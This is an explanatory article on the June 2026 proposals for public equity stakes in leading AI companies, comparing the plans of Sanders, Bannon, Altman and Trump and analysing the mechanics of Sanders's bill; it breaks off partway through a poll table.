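# Public ownership of AI companies: the agreement between Trump's populist wing and progressives in June 2026

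## What was proposed in June 2026, and by whom

In June 2026 four people said that the public should own part of the leading American artificial intelligence companies. They were Bernie Sanders, the democratic socialist senator from Vermont; President Donald Trump; Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now the best-known critic of large technology companies inside Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement; and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Sanders and Bannon wanted a law forcing each company to give the public half of its shares, while Altman had in mind a much smaller gift of shares and Trump spoke only of "pieces".

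In Fortune magazine's AI newsletter on June 9, Nolan (2026), *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, treated these statements as a single story and described "an unusual ideological convergence". She quoted Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI. He thought that progressive Democrats and the Trump administration had started far apart and reached "the same basic intuition" that the wealth from AI should not go only to a handful of private owners. Nolan also warned that the plans were very different. She described the scheme she attributed jointly to Trump and OpenAI as voluntary, and Sanders's as compulsory.

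The headline of Nolan's article has "Trump and progressive Democrats", while its web address has "MAGA and progressive Democrats say yes". The headline fits the contents better, since Nolan's evidence from the right consists of Trump's remarks and Bannon's demand and includes nothing on what MAGA voters think of public ownership. Another Fortune journalist, Lichtenberg (2026), did report growing unease about AI among those voters in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, though unease about AI does not imply support for public ownership. The label "progressive Democrats" is also loose, because the only progressive politician Nolan names is Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate. Bannon and Sanders both asked for 50%, so Bannon's demand was no larger, although Nolan writes that he went "further".

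### From April to July

- April 6: OpenAI published a set of policy ideas, introduced on its website in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One of them was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.
- June 1: Sanders (2026), in *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a speech on the Senate floor, announced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund. Some reports say June 2, probably because outlets such as The Washington Times (2026) covered his Monday video the next day.
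- About June 3: Altman met Sanders in the senator's office for nearly an hour, at Altman's request, and supported public equity but not the 50%. The Associated Press reporters Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*, place the meeting in that week without giving the day.
- June 4: The Washington news site NOTUS disclosed that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about acquiring shares. According to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which relied on anonymous sources, Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025.
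- June 5: Trump told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces" of the companies could go to the American public. He also confirmed, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring 'Pieces'*, that he was discussing this with the companies' leaders.
- June 17: The news site Semafor reported that two Cabinet members favoured different homes for any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred Trump Accounts, the tax-favoured investment accounts for children that the 2025 tax law created, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund.
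- June 18: Sanders introduced his bill and published its text. The announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, put the possible payment at more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America.
- July 2: The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. A person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and the aim was for other AI companies to give similar stakes.

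The order of events makes it seem less likely that four people arrived at the idea independently. Altman had been pressing it on Trump in private for more than a year before Trump mentioned it on the plane. Sanders quoted OpenAI's April paper in his Senate speech as proof that leading AI companies had endorsed a public fund. His own plan made a far larger claim on the industry, and he later told a radio interviewer, in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about it. When reporters pointed out to Trump that a democratic socialist had proposed something similar, he answered, as Cappelletti and Kim report, that the economic views of his voters and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". His motive may have differed from Sanders's, however. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed his interest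 to "a dealmaker's eye for profit" rather than populism.

### Shares, dilution and votes

All four proposals concern an equity stake, which means ownership of part of a company through its shares. If a company worth $1,000 has issued 100 shares, each share is a hundredth of the company and worth $10. For each share, a shareholder has a right to a hundredth of any dividend (money that the directors decide to pay out to shareholders), a hundredth of whatever remains if the company closes and pays its debts, and usually one vote in the election of directors. Dividends are not guaranteed. A company that loses money or spends its profits on growth may not pay one for a very long time, and until it does, shareholders can get cash only by selling their shares.

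Suppose the law now requires this company to give the government a 50% stake. The company issues 100 new shares to the government, for a total of 200, and the existing owners keep all of theirs. The founder still has 60 shares, but they are now 30% of the company, down from 60%. This drop in the existing owners' percentage is called dilution. Because the government paid nothing, the company is still worth $1,000, so each share has dropped from $10 to $5.

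Companies often dilute their owners when they raise money, and the owners usually agree because the company receives cash. If an outside investor had paid $1,000 for those 100 new shares, the founder's percentage would have fallen just as far, but the company would have been worth $2,000 and each share would still have been worth $10. When a company gives new shares away or pays a tax in them, both the founder's percentage and the value of each share fall.

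The reduction depends heavily on the size of the stake. To give a newcomer a fraction *f* of the company, a company with *N* shares must issue *N* × *f* / (1 − *f*) new ones. That is 100 new shares for every 100 old ones for a 50% stake, and about 5.3 for a 5% stake. In the example, a 50% stake would halve both the founder's 60% holding and the $10 share price. A 5% stake would reduce them to 57% and $9.50, a loss that many owners might accept for the sake of good relations with Washington.

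The government's stake can also be diluted. If it received 5% of a company today and the company sold a large block of new shares next year, its stake would fall below 5% unless a rule protected it. Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, has such a rule. It requires a company to hand over newly issued shares until the Treasury holds half of the total, and imposes a further tax in shares whenever the company issues more.

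Besides their financial value, voting shares let their holder vote on directors and major decisions. A holder with exactly half of the votes can block anything that needs a majority, but needs support from at least one other shareholder to pass anything. Sanders told the Senate that the government would use its votes and board seats both to block harmful decisions and to promote good policies, but half of the votes would guarantee only the power to block. Half of the shares may not carry half of the votes, because many technology companies give their founders a special class of share with ten or more votes each. The Senate bill addresses this by giving the government half of every class.

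A passive stake is held for its financial return, without using votes or board seats. Its value would rise and fall exactly as a voting stake of the same size would, so the choice between them does not directly affect the size of an AI dividend, a regular cash payment to the public financed by ownership of AI companies. The choice matters a great deal to Sanders, whose staff told the Associated Press that he wanted 50% so that the public would have decision-making power.

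### Where the shares would go

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns and runs for the public's benefit. Norway built the world's largest from its oil, and by Sanders's figure it now holds more than $2 trillion. The nearest American model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state set up fifty years ago with oil revenue. It pays residents a yearly dividend that varies considerably. The findings at the start of Sanders's bill list payments of $3,284 a person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

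Sanders and Altman have both cited or borrowed from Alaska's oil fund. Semafor reported that Altman had pictured a hybrid of the Alaska fund and Trump Accounts. But an oil fund receives cash, which its managers can spread over thousands of investments, whereas a fund that received shares in AI companies would start with a few large holdings in one industry, some of them in companies that lose money. Nolan makes a similar objection, and adds that nobody can confidently value a donated stake before the company's shares trade publicly. OpenAI's April paper avoided some of the difficulty by suggesting that the Public Wealth Fund buy "diversified, long-term assets", including shares of firms that merely use AI. It left the source of the money for policymakers and AI companies to work out together later.

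### Two companies about to sell shares

The doubt about price was pressing in June because the two best-known AI developers were each preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Before an IPO, a company's value is an estimate based on what private investors paid in the latest funding round, while afterwards the market sets a price every trading day.

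Anthropic (2026), OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the Claude models, announced on June 1, the day of Sanders's speech, that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The S-1 is the registration statement for an American IPO, and a company may first submit it confidentially. OpenAI announced its own submission on June 8, three days after Trump's remarks, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), but had not decided the timing of any share sale. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was further along in the process. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) valued SpaceX at about $1.8 trillion, Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion.

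Nolan argued that a small donation before the IPO "costs relatively little" for the companies and wins political goodwill at a time of public anxiety about jobs. The claim about cost is doubtful. Five percent of OpenAI was worth roughly $42.6 billion at the March valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), and if the market later values the company at twice as much, the donors will have given up twice as much. Donating early does mean that fewer people bear the dilution, because shareholders before an IPO are mostly founders, employees and large investors, while those afterwards include pension funds and ordinary savers, some of the same people the public stake is supposed to help.

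A government that wants a share of the gains has a stronger reason to act quickly, since any jump in value at the IPO goes to existing shareholders. Trump seems to have had the sums in mind when he told reporters "there's so much money, it's so big". But a successful IPO gives a company less reason to give anything away. After SpaceX's IPO went well, Semafor reported that people in Washington were asking whether OpenAI's competitors would ever cede equity. Trump had promised a White House meeting with AI executives for the second week of June, but it had not taken place by June 17.

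### The four proposals compared

Bannon agrees with Sanders, and Trump with Altman, on the two points that matter most to the companies: the size of the stake and whether they could refuse. The proposals therefore do not divide by party on these points. Bannon told NOTUS that the government should not accept "tip money" but should force the companies to give up half of their equity, "to be dispersed to American citizens". That wording suggests he wanted citizens to hold the shares themselves, whereas Sanders would keep them in a fund, but Bannon did not say how this would work.

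Trump's position is the least clear. Estimates of 1% to 5% came from industry sources, not from him. He said only that he was considering dividend payments, and Vice President JD Vance later indicated that he preferred "pre-distribution" to cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means giving people assets at the outset so that they collect the returns themselves, which would suit Trump Accounts better than yearly cheques.

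Chaudhry complained on June 9 that neither the voluntary plan nor Sanders's had settled who would run the fund, whether it would vote its shares, or how households would receive a dividend. Sanders's bill of June 18 would have a seven-member commission run the fund and vote its shares, and would leave Congress to decide how to pay the dividend. The table shows the positions as of early July.

| | Size of stake | Voluntary or compulsory | Votes | Who gets the money |
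|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders | 50% of each company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue | Compulsory: a one-time tax paid in new shares, with top-ups when a company issues more | Yes, with board seats; a public commission votes the shares | A public fund, for direct payments and public services; division between them unspecified |
| Bannon | 50% | Compulsory; legal method unspecified | Unspecified | American citizens; method unspecified |
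| Altman | No figure in April; 5% in the July report | Voluntary, with other leading AI companies giving similar stakes | Unspecified | Every citizen, through a Public Wealth Fund or a similar vehicle; final form undecided |
| Trump | Unspecified ("pieces") | Voluntary, according to reports of the talks | Unspecified | "The American public"; officials had discussed Trump Accounts and a sovereign wealth fund, with no decision |

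## Sanders: half of the stock, taken by law, with votes

Bernie Sanders wants the public to own shares at least as much for the votes as for the dividends. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times opinion piece from early June, he complained that a handful of billionaires were deciding the future of AI "with virtually no democratic input". He thinks the public is owed a say and a share of the returns because the companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, mostly without asking or paying.

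Sanders told the Associated Press that a 5% stake and his own plan were "two very different things", and imagined Altman and Trump hoping to "buy off the public" with the smaller stake. On June 18, the day he introduced his bill, he told reporters that he was no Luddite but that Americans should be able to "stop what's bad" (Munis, 2026, *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*). His Senate office added in a press release that they must be able to slow AI down. That is a lot of control to get from a shareholding, and whether the bill would provide it depends on the details of its text.

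### Which companies would have to pay

The U.S. Senate bill would create an excise tax, a tax on a particular product or activity, like those on gasoline and tobacco. The threshold of $200 million a year applies to gross receipts from AI, meaning everything that comes in from sales before costs, so OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify even while they lose money. Companies under common control count as one, which stops a group from spreading its AI sales over several subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Four kinds of business count as AI:

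- AI data centers, meaning sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware needs.
- AI computing infrastructure, meaning chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for use in such data centers or in training and running models at scale.
- AI services, meaning the development, distribution or sale of a model whose training took at least 10^25 operations (individual calculations). The Treasury would adjust this number every year as training methods become more efficient.
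- Advanced robotics, meaning machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial tasks with at least some independence from human control.

These definitions cover far more than chatbot makers. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used in AI, would owe half of its AI business, and so would large cloud companies and probably some makers of warehouse robots. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion. That is nearly four times the combined June value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (which owns xAI), the companies Sanders usually names.

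The bill may go further than Sanders intends, since it covers any business "engaged in activities related to" the four categories. Read literally, it could require a construction firm that builds data centers to give the government half of its stock. The Treasury could narrow this by regulation. A company that only uses AI in its own work seems not to be covered, because it does not develop, distribute or sell a model.

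The bill also leaves unclear whether foreign companies would have to pay. Its definition covers "any corporation or partnership" without mentioning where it is based, so it could include the Asian companies that are among the largest suppliers of AI hardware. But the bill has special rules for American companies that move abroad, which would hardly be necessary if the tax applied to foreign companies. Sanders speaks only of the largest companies "in our country".

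### How the tax in shares works

A company would have to issue new shares rather than hand over ones it had bought back from investors. It would have to do so even if its charter (the founding document that sets its internal rules) capped the number of shares or required shareholders to approve an increase. Since this would not require cash, a company with heavy losses could comply as easily as a profitable one.

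Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it would recur because of the follow-on tax on later share issues. Suppose a company with 1,000 shares issues 1,000 more to the fund, and a year later it sells 250 new shares to a new investor. The follow-on tax would then give the fund another 250.

| | Before the tax | After the tax | After the sale to an investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old owners | 1,000 shares (100%) | 1,000 shares (50%) | 1,000 shares (40%) |
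| Public fund | none | 1,000 shares (50%) | 1,250 shares (50%) |
| New investor | none | none | 250 shares (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

The sale dilutes only the old owners, whose stake falls from 50% to 40%. The fund's stake stays at 50% as long as the rule applies and the fund keeps its shares.

When the company raises money by selling shares, the follow-on tax also, in effect, moves half that amount from the old owners to the public. Suppose the company is worth $1 million after the first tax, so the fund and the old owners each have $500,000. A fair price for the investor's 10% is about $111,000, which raises the company's value to about $1,111,000. The fund's half is now worth about $556,000, a gain of $56,000 for which it paid nothing. The old owners' 40% is worth about $444,000, a loss of $56,000. Without the follow-on tax, they would have lost nothing in the sale.

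AI companies often raise money to pay for expensive data centers, so the follow-on tax could eventually matter a great deal to their founders and early investors. It would also apply to shares given to employees as pay, including shares promised before the bill became law. If a company owed its engineers 100 shares under an old contract, it would also have to issue 100 shares to the fund.

Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing equity. The tax falls on "equity interests", which means stock in a corporation or a partner's share of a partnership, so it doesn't cover ordinary loans. But a company with large debts is more likely to fail if its revenue falls short, and the bill forbids the fund to bail companies out. The follow-on tax therefore protects the public's percentage but encourages borrowing that puts the value of the public's shares at greater risk.

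### Break-ups, penalties and moves abroad

Sanders admitted in his opinion piece that a large public stake is "complicated" when AI is only part of a company's business. His bill would break such companies up. The Federal Trade Commission, an antitrust agency, would make each one separate its AI business from everything else within 90 days of the law's enactment or of first meeting the definition of an AI company. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, might give its shareholders stock in a new AI company, which would then issue the same amount to the fund. The public would own half of the AI company and none of the search business.

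Ninety days is very little time for such a separation. The breakup of the telephone company AT&T took two years after it settled with the American government in January 1982. AT&T's local telephone networks were physically distinct, whereas Google runs its AI models inside its search engine and email, on data centers that serve all of its products. The bill has no rules for dividing shared buildings, staff or software. Delay would not postpone the tax, since the Treasury would impose it when the separation was complete or at the deadline, whichever came first.

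Another part of the separation rule could change who owns companies that do nothing but AI. It bars an AI company from being "held by any entity engaged in any business other than" AI, but the bill does not define "held". If the word covers any shareholding, Microsoft would have to sell its large stake in OpenAI, Google and Amazon would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic, and pension funds might have to sell their shares too. If it means control, they could all keep their shares.

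The penalty for underpaying the tax is based on a 60% rate. To give the Treasury 60%, a company with 1,000 existing shares would have to issue 1,500 new ones, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary 50%. The drafters presumably meant that a company caught underpaying should end up 60% publicly owned, but the bill as written is harsher. The company would owe the original tax plus a penalty equal to the difference between the 60% amount and what it has paid. A company that paid nothing would owe 1,000 shares in tax and 1,500 as a penalty, which would give the government 71%. The bill also sets a flat $1 million penalty for failing to file the tax return. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* mistakenly describes this as the penalty for not handing over the shares.

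Large customers would have to report what they spend on AI, to help the Treasury find the companies that owe the tax. Sanders's summary of the Senate bill sets the reporting threshold at $25 million of purchases.

An American company might try to escape the bill by putting itself under a new foreign parent, known as an inversion. The bill would treat the parent as American if the old shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if the group's managers worked mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. A group with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt. These rules apply only when a foreign company takes over an existing American one, so they would not stop founders from setting up their next company in London or Toronto.

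### Who would use the votes

A new seven-member body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would vote the shares. The president would choose its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and for the seats reserved for labor, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The House speaker would supply those for the vice-chair and for the experts on fund management and privacy. At most four members could belong to the same party.

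The leaders who write the lists both come from their chamber's majority party, though Sanders's press release calls the names "bipartisan." For five of the seats they must consult the senior minority member of a committee, but they need not take the advice. Republicans held both posts and the White House when Sanders introduced the bill, so they would have drawn up every list and made every choice, limited only by the rule that at least three of the seven members could not be Republicans. Progressives who like the Commission may be picturing one appointed by a president they support.

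Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress has traditionally set these conditions for agencies it wants to keep at a distance from the White House. The bill does not stagger the terms, so most of the seats could fall vacant at about the same time and one president could replace nearly the whole Commission. The public would not elect the members, and a president could not dismiss them for an unpopular vote, although Sanders told reporters that the Commission's decisions would be "accountable to the public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

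Under strict conflict-of-interest rules, members could not own AI shares, have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving. The Commission would publish its votes at each company every quarter. The drafting is inconsistent here too. One clause bars anyone who sits on an AI company's board from being a commissioner, while another requires the Commission to report on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors".

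The Commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Making as much money as possible is not one of them. Members would probably sue a pension fund that managed its shares this way, and a company director normally owes loyalty to the company and its shareholders. But the bill would make pursuing the five goals a proper purpose for the directors the Commission chooses to represent the fund on company boards, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests" of the company. Nobody could challenge these directors, or a board decision made on these grounds, for pursuing the goals.

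Suppose a company could earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model before safety testing is complete. An ordinary director who voted to wait would want to be able to show that waiting was good for the company in the long run, while a director sent by the Commission could just say it was safer. This may be the most radical part of the bill, since it changes what a board can lawfully do as well as who sits on it. The goals also conflict, and the bill does not rank them. A data center might create thousands of jobs and use enormous amounts of electricity, and the Commission's directors would have to decide which mattered more.

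### Whether half of the votes gives control

Half of the votes would guarantee the Commission only the power to block decisions. Its practical power would depend on who owned the other half.

The Commission would probably have full control of a company with many small shareholders. At most large American companies, the candidates for director who get the most votes win, and many shareholders never vote. If the fund and private investors each have 1,000 shares, but the holders of 100 private shares do not vote, the Commission casts 1,000 of the 1,900 votes and can choose the whole board. Sanders promised "equal representation" on boards in his opinion piece, but the bill has no such limit and directs the Commission to win as many seats as its shares allow.

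The result could be very different at a company whose founder and a few investors own the entire private half. If they all vote against the fund, the result is a tie, and under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, sitting directors stay in office until someone wins their seats. The bill reserves no seats for the public, so the old board could stay on without a public member until the two sides made a deal or a court intervened. The fund's position would be a little stronger where a special class of share elects directors. Anthropic has given such shares to a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. The fund would receive half of every class, so it would have as many of these votes as the trust, and neither could choose those directors alone.

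A tie would damage Sanders's case because he wants the public to be able to block company decisions. The fund could veto only matters that need shareholders' approval, such as a merger or a change to the charter. Executives usually decide when to train or release a model without a shareholder vote. Stopping them would take an order from a majority of the directors, so if the board split evenly, the release would go ahead. A stake of 50% plus one share would remove this problem at almost no extra cost to the owners.

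Small changes in ownership could also change who controls votes. If the company bought back 100 of the private shares, the fund would have a majority, with 1,000 of 1,900 shares, so private owners would have good reason to oppose buybacks. If the fund sold shares, it would lose its veto whenever the private owners voted together. The text seems to leave the Commission free to sell by choice, because it says only that no payment to the public "shall require" a sale, although Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars that supports a tax paid in shares, suggested that the government could regularly sell some of the stock without reducing its influence. That might be true of a 70% stake, but at exactly 50% any sale would reduce the fund's influence. The follow-on tax would not restore what the fund sold, because it counts only newly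 issued shares.

The bill's rule on competition may also prevent what Sanders says he wants. It bars the Commission from using its votes at two competing companies to coordinate how they compete, or in a way that has that effect. This sensibly guards against a government-run cartel, since the same seven people would hold half of every major AI developer. But if the Commission made OpenAI delay its next model, Anthropic and Google would gain customers, and the obvious remedy would be to make all three delay together. A court could easily find that this coordinates their competition. The Commission could argue that a safety rule applied equally to everyone is not coordination, but the clause has no exception for safety.

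Sanders also said, according to Roll Call, that board members could work to stop decisions that might cause widespread job loss. The AI companies' customers would make most of those decisions. If a bank replaces its call center with an AI system, the bank's managers dismiss the staff, and the fund would have no seat on the bank's board. The fund's directors at the AI company could refuse to sell the system, but they could not tell customers how many people to employ.

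### The bill in Congress

On June 18 the Senate numbered the bill S. 4825 and sent it to the Committee on Finance, which handles taxes. Sanders told reporters that day that he had discussed it with other senators, but he had no cosponsors and, as Munis noted, named no allies. In mid-August the public record still listed Sanders as the only sponsor and showed no action after the referral. Roll Call had said from the beginning that the bill was unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when a two-year Congress ends, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so by early December S. 4825 had a few weeks left.

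Sanders found more support outside Congress. The progressive campaign group MoveOn started a petition for the bill, *Tell Congress*, and *The Criticisms of Bernie's AI Wealth Fund Idea Don't Hold Up* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, defended the bill against both sceptics of AI and opponents of public ownership.

Others on the left shared Bernie Sanders's aims but wanted different means. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the progressive Democrat from Massachusetts, published her own plan to tax AI in Time magazine a few days before his opinion piece appeared (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). She would tax the energy that data centers use, which would raise money for the public without making the government a shareholder. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier also preferred taxes of this kind in *Bernie Sanders'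 AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). To influence how companies behave, they would have governments build public AI models that private ones must compete with, and they pointed to Apertus, a model that Swiss universities trained on public supercomputers. They conceded that Apertus does not seriously compete with the best commercial models, so it is hard to see how a public model of that quality could change OpenAI's behavior. They worried that under Bernie Sanders's plan, a government that profits from AI companies would start to protect them.

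It is hard to tell how much of the silence in Congress was about public ownership, because Sanders is often alone in the Senate on AI. His March bill to halt data center construction also had no Senate cosponsor when the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* appeared, although Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York was leading the same effort in the House. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that none of the nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates it asked had embraced another of his demands, that companies stop building machines humans cannot control. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment, and Representative Ro Khanna of California did not address the demand directly. Axios did not ask them about the wealth fund, so their caution is at most a hint of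 what they thought of it.

By September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a fellow progressive, had proposed a different bill. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which they define partly as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. It would also pause the most advanced AI work until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The government could therefore stop a release at any AI company without owning shares in it. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it too was unlikely to pass.

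## Bannon and the populist right: half of the stock, given to citizens

Steve Bannon demanded half of the stock in two sentences he gave NOTUS for its June 4 article on the share talks. He took the talks as a sign that AI companies were afraid of public scrutiny and regulation. "You can smell the stench of desperation emanating from the oligarchs", he said, as they rushed toward a "public market takeout". He presumably meant the coming IPOs, which would let founders and early investors turn their shares into cash. He dismissed a small donated stake as "tip money" and wanted the government to "force them to cough up 50% of the equity" and distribute it to American citizens.

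NOTUS paraphrased this as a call to take "as much as 50%", which makes half sound like an upper limit, but Bannon simply demanded half. He left out nearly everything else a bill would need, including which companies would have to give up stock, whether chipmakers and cloud companies would count, and whether citizens could sell what they received. "Dispersed" is also ambiguous, since the government could hand out the shares, put them in personal accounts, or sell them and send people the cash. The most natural reading is that citizens would own the shares themselves, which would make his plan work very differently from Sanders's.

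### Half of a company in 300 million hands

The United States has more than 300 million citizens, so if they divided half of a company equally, each would own less than two billionths of it. If these were ordinary voting shares, they would carry as many votes in total as the shares in Sanders's fund. But the seven members of Sanders's commission would vote as a block, while very few citizens would study a company's voting papers for such a tiny holding.

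If the founder and a few investors owned the other half of the stock and always voted, while only one citizen in five did, the old owners would cast 50 votes for every 10 from citizens. They would win with 83% of the votes cast even if every citizen who voted opposed them, so the public would have almost no control over the company despite owning half of it.

Citizens could let someone else vote on their behalf, as many shareholders already do, and an organization that collected enough of these proxies could become powerful. But Bannon did not mention votes, so it is unclear whether he wants the public to have any say in how the companies behave.

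Citizens might also sell their shares. In 1992 the Russian government gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people quickly sold their vouchers, often very cheaply, and company managers and a small group of investors ended up with much of the control. Congress could prevent this by banning sales for, say, ten years, but then families that needed money could not sell their shares to get it.

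A single handout would also exclude anyone born after it. The citizens' half would shrink over time as the companies issued new shares. Sanders's follow-on tax tops up one fund, but Bannon would have to top up 300 million separate holdings or accept that the half would gradually fall to a third or a quarter.

Giving the shares to citizens does have a serious advantage for people who distrust Washington. No president could appoint the people who vote the shares, and no agency would gain power over what the companies build. The policy would also be hard to undo. A later Congress could abolish Sanders's commission or spend his fund on something else, but few members could take shares back from nearly every voter in the country and win re-election.

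### Whether Bannon went further than Sanders

Sanders and Bannon both demanded half of the companies' equity, although Nolan wrote that Bannon "went further." She described Sanders's plan as a "one-off 50% tax raid," which makes it sound milder than Bannon's demand, but later in the article she called Sanders's bill a mandatory 50% equity transfer.

Sanders goes further in most other ways, with his board seats, break-ups and follow-on tax. He also wants the public to use its votes to stop harmful decisions, which would be nearly impossible if citizens held their shares individually. Bannon's plan is more radical only in that it would be harder to reverse, though his language is rougher. NOTUS wrote that Bannon's view was "like Sanders", but its article gives no sign that it interviewed either man about the difference.

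### What the populist right holds against the AI companies

Bannon hosts *War Room*, a podcast influential among Trump's supporters. According to Lichtenberg, its episodes have attacked AI companies for stealing copyrighted work, destroying jobs, and putting enormous power in the hands of a few unelected technologists. Republican lawmakers also raised concerns about child safety and tried several times to introduce bills on it and on job losses.

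In May more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon and the conservative activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, made the security case in a letter asking him to test and approve the most powerful models before their release. The conservative group Humans First organized the letter. The signatories warned that AI could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, and they wanted the government to treat it as seriously as nuclear systems and aviation. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that they also objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public "without safeguards or accountability".

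Giving citizens half of the stock would be a poor remedy for most of these complaints. It fits job losses best, since a worker replaced by AI would own a little of what replaced her, but she would get no more than a neighbor who kept his job. If a company trained its models on stolen books, it owes the writers money, and equal shares for every citizen would mostly go to people who never wrote a book. Owning shares would not make a chatbot safer for a child. Spreading the stock among citizens would reduce the wealth of the few technologists in power, but they would still make most of the decisions.

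The letter's own remedy, government approval, deals with safety much more directly. But if officials blocked a model that a company had spent billions of dollars on, the company's share price would probably fall, and every citizen would lose a little money. Bannon's June demand would therefore give the whole electorate a financial reason to dislike the strict approval process he had asked for in May.

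### The break with the White House

The quarrel began well before anyone talked about shares. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government. That spring House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state AI laws into their tax bill, which also created Trump Accounts. Bannon campaigned against the ban, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump instead issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

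By the spring of 2026 the two sides were still far apart. Axios reported that the prevailing view in the White House was that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly and getting rid of most state laws. Even officials who favored testing models had backed away from the idea of government approval. By then Bannon had been warning Trump's supporters about mass job losses for more than a year. He said the letter "takes us next level".

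Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order that asks, but does not require, AI companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. The populists had most wanted the review to be mandatory. Weeks earlier, Trump had backed out of signing a reportedly stronger order. The White House had also rebuffed the Republican bills on jobs and child safety every time, according to Lichtenberg.

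Bannon demanded half of the stock two days after the order. The timing suggests that he saw public ownership as another way to attack companies the White House would not regulate, rather than as a policy he had worked on for its own sake.

### Who else on the right asked for shares

In the June reports, Bannon is the only prominent figure on the populist right who supports a compulsory public stake. Trump was describing something closer to Altman's voluntary plan when he spoke of "pieces" of the companies, but his remarks helped make support for a compulsory stake look like a movement.

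Other critics of the industry on the right raised other issues. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, one of the best-known Republican sceptics of large technology companies, told Cappelletti and Kim in the same week that Congress should stop new data centers until their owners agreed to pay for their own electricity, power grids and water. Their article was about public ownership, but they quoted nothing from Hawley on it. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida supported a state bill to protect consumers from higher electricity prices caused by data centers. Kremer and Steinhauser signed a letter about testing, and Axios' account of it contains no request for shares. This is weak evidence of their views on public ownership, because they wrote the letter two weeks before Sanders announced his plan.

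David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, condemned Sanders's plan as nationalization, and some Republican senators doubted that the government should own any part of the companies. Sacks is closer to Silicon Valley investors than to Bannon's audience, so his view is weak evidence of what populists think. Still, the "MAGA wing" in favor of public equity is one podcast host with a large following, and it would take polls to show whether his followers agree with him.

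### How Republicans see AI

The best single poll on distrust of AI is Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,397 American adults interviewed by telephone from March 19 to 23, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points for the whole sample and would be larger for each party.

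| | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
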